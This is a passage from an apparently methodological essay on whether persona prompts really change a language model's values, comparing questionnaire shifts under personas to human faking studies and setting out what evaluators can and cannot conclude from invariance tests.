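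A model's trained defaults may hide a real value shift. A model given a ruthless persona might bargain harder in every negotiation but still refuse to help with fraud, because it was trained to refuse harmful requests. A test that included only fraud requests would miss the shift. Refusals can also distort questionnaire results. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites refusal rates near 30% for major language models on standard human scales. If a study records refusals as neutral answers, the persona will appear to have had no effect on those items.

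Reverse-keyed items don't detect a preference for admirable answers, so it needs a separate test. Anglim et al. (2017) describe ways to measure each item's desirability, such as asking people to rate it or comparing average answers under honest and faking instructions. If an item's desirability predicts the persona's shift better than its loading on the value does, the prompt may have strengthened the model's preference for admirable answers. This test works best with items that measure the value equally well but differ in how flattering they are.

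The causes can also occur together, in which case the columns will give mixed results. Rewriting the items might halve a shift, and a new scenario might halve it again. The sizes of the shifts are then more informative than a pass or fail. The PVQ has no reverse-keyed items, so a full comparison needs to add some, as well as new scenarios.

### What happens when people fake

Studies of people instructed to fake a questionnaire are a useful comparison because the researchers know what caused the shift in answers. A few sentences of instructions can't have changed anyone's personality. If failing an invariance test reliably indicated surface-level compliance, faked questionnaires should consistently fail the test.

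In *Modeling faking good on personality items*, Zickar and Robie (1999) had military recruits complete a personality inventory honestly, with instructions to make a good impression, or with the same instructions and coaching. Faking changed the recruits' estimated trait levels a great deal, but few items functioned differently across the conditions. On an item-level test, the fakers would have looked much like people whose personalities had really changed.

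*An Item-Level Analysis for Detecting Faking on Personality Tests* (Liu and Zhang, 2020) found more distortion. Chinese students answered once honestly and once as if applying for a job they really wanted. Three of the 16 conscientiousness items and half of the neuroticism items shifted significantly in their estimated positions on the trait scale, and the neuroticism items moved in both directions. These counts partly reflect how precisely each item's position was estimated. A shift of 1.89 for an item about wasting time was not significant, while a shift of 0.23 for one about seldom feeling blue was. The students also faked only mildly, raising their conscientiousness scores by 0.24 standard deviations.

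Evidence on factor structure is similarly mixed. *Faking Effects on the Factor Structure of a Quasi-Ipsative Forced-Choice Personality Inventory* (Martínez, Moscoso and Lado, 2021) lists five studies of ordinary rating questionnaires in which faking left the structure intact, three in which it reduced the number of factors and two in which it added factors. In the paper's own study, 1,141 students chose among equally desirable statements, and faking left the five factors intact. However, *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* lists a changed factor structure among the known effects of faking, along with higher averages, less variation, lower reliability and poorer predictions.

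Some of this disagreement may arise because people don't fake every item. Seitz and Ulitzsch (2026) note in *Faking in high stakes personality assessments* that test-takers also want to seem credible and stay true to themselves, so faking probably varies from item to item. Someone who fakes only some items could then fail an invariance test that someone who fakes more of them would pass.

Faking may show more clearly in the correlations between traits. Ziegler and Buehner (2008), in *Modeling Socially Desirable Responding and Its Effects*, gave 341 psychology students a 240-item Big Five questionnaire twice. The second time, about half had to imagine that their answers would decide whether they got a university place. These students described themselves as far more conscientious and less neurotic, but no more open. The correlation between their neuroticism and conscientiousness went from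 −.15 to −.72, while in the honest group it stayed at about −.35. The students who faked apparently answered the items on both traits to fit a single idea of a good applicant.

Surface-level compliance can make answers about different constructs too similar while answers within each construct stay consistent. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's simulated employees fit this description better than a persona that shifts one item but not another, because their subscales were too similar to one another.

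Job applicants show a related pattern on values. *Values assessment for personnel selection* (Anglim, Molloy and colleagues, 2021) compared the PVQ answers of 7,884 applicants with those of 1,806 similar non-applicants. Applicants rated universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security higher, and power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction lower. The five values they rated higher are next to each other on Schwartz's circle, as are the five they rated lower. The structure of the answers was largely the same in both groups.

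Nobody had told these applicants to fake their answers, and some of the difference may be real. But Anglim and colleagues think the applicants exaggerated how responsible and considerate they were. If so, people can apparently shift their answers around the value circle in an orderly way just by presenting themselves as good employees. That weakens the case that the orderly shifts produced by Rozen and colleagues' value personas reflect a disposition.

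Ziegler and Buehner's design also suggests a better test than invariance. They used the two groups to separate variation due to faking from variation due to traits, then checked which predicted grades in a statistics exam at least two months later. Only the traits did. The whole statistical model explained 22% of the variation in grades in the honest group, compared with 5% among the fakers. A persona study could likewise check whether the part of the answers that the prompt changed predicts the language model's decisions in a separate task. The method requires faking on at least two traits, so a persona study would have to measure more than one value.

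### What evaluators can conclude

How much a failed test should change an evaluator's mind depends on how often each explanation leads to failure:

> new odds of compliance = old odds × P(failure if compliance) / P(failure if disposition)

Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that a persona is merely compliant or has a real disposition. If 80% of compliant personas and 60% of those with a real disposition would fail the test, a failure raises the probability of compliance to only 57%. If 90% of those with a real disposition would fail, because the people portrayed have their own sensitivities and opinions, a failure lowers the probability to 47%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for language models. But some value scales fail across countries and some faked questionnaires pass, which suggests that the two kinds of persona may fail at similar rates.

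From questionnaire results alone, an evaluator can report that a prompt changed a model's answers, by how much, and on which items. If scalar invariance fails by a wide margin, and still fails with other anchor items, question orders and answer formats, the evaluator can also conclude that a change in one trait doesn't explain the whole shift, and that the average is a poor summary of it. For example, the evaluator can say that the model gave higher ratings to the item about a strong state under the officer persona, but not that the persona made the model value security more.

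The evaluator can't conclude from a failed test that the shift is superficial, that it would disappear in a new scenario, or that another model would react the same way. Passing doesn't justify the opposite claims either, since a model that recognizes what each item measures could also pass.

A finding of surface-level compliance needs two further results. First, the shift should shrink when the items are replaced with ones that don't reveal what they measure, and by more than would be expected just because the new items measure the value less well. Second, the shift should be absent from decisions in which the value matters, in a test sensitive enough to detect it. To check the test's sensitivity, the researcher could give the model a direct instruction, such as to check every payment twice, and confirm that its decisions change. If they don't, the lack of change under the persona is weak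 evidence that the compliance was only surface-level.
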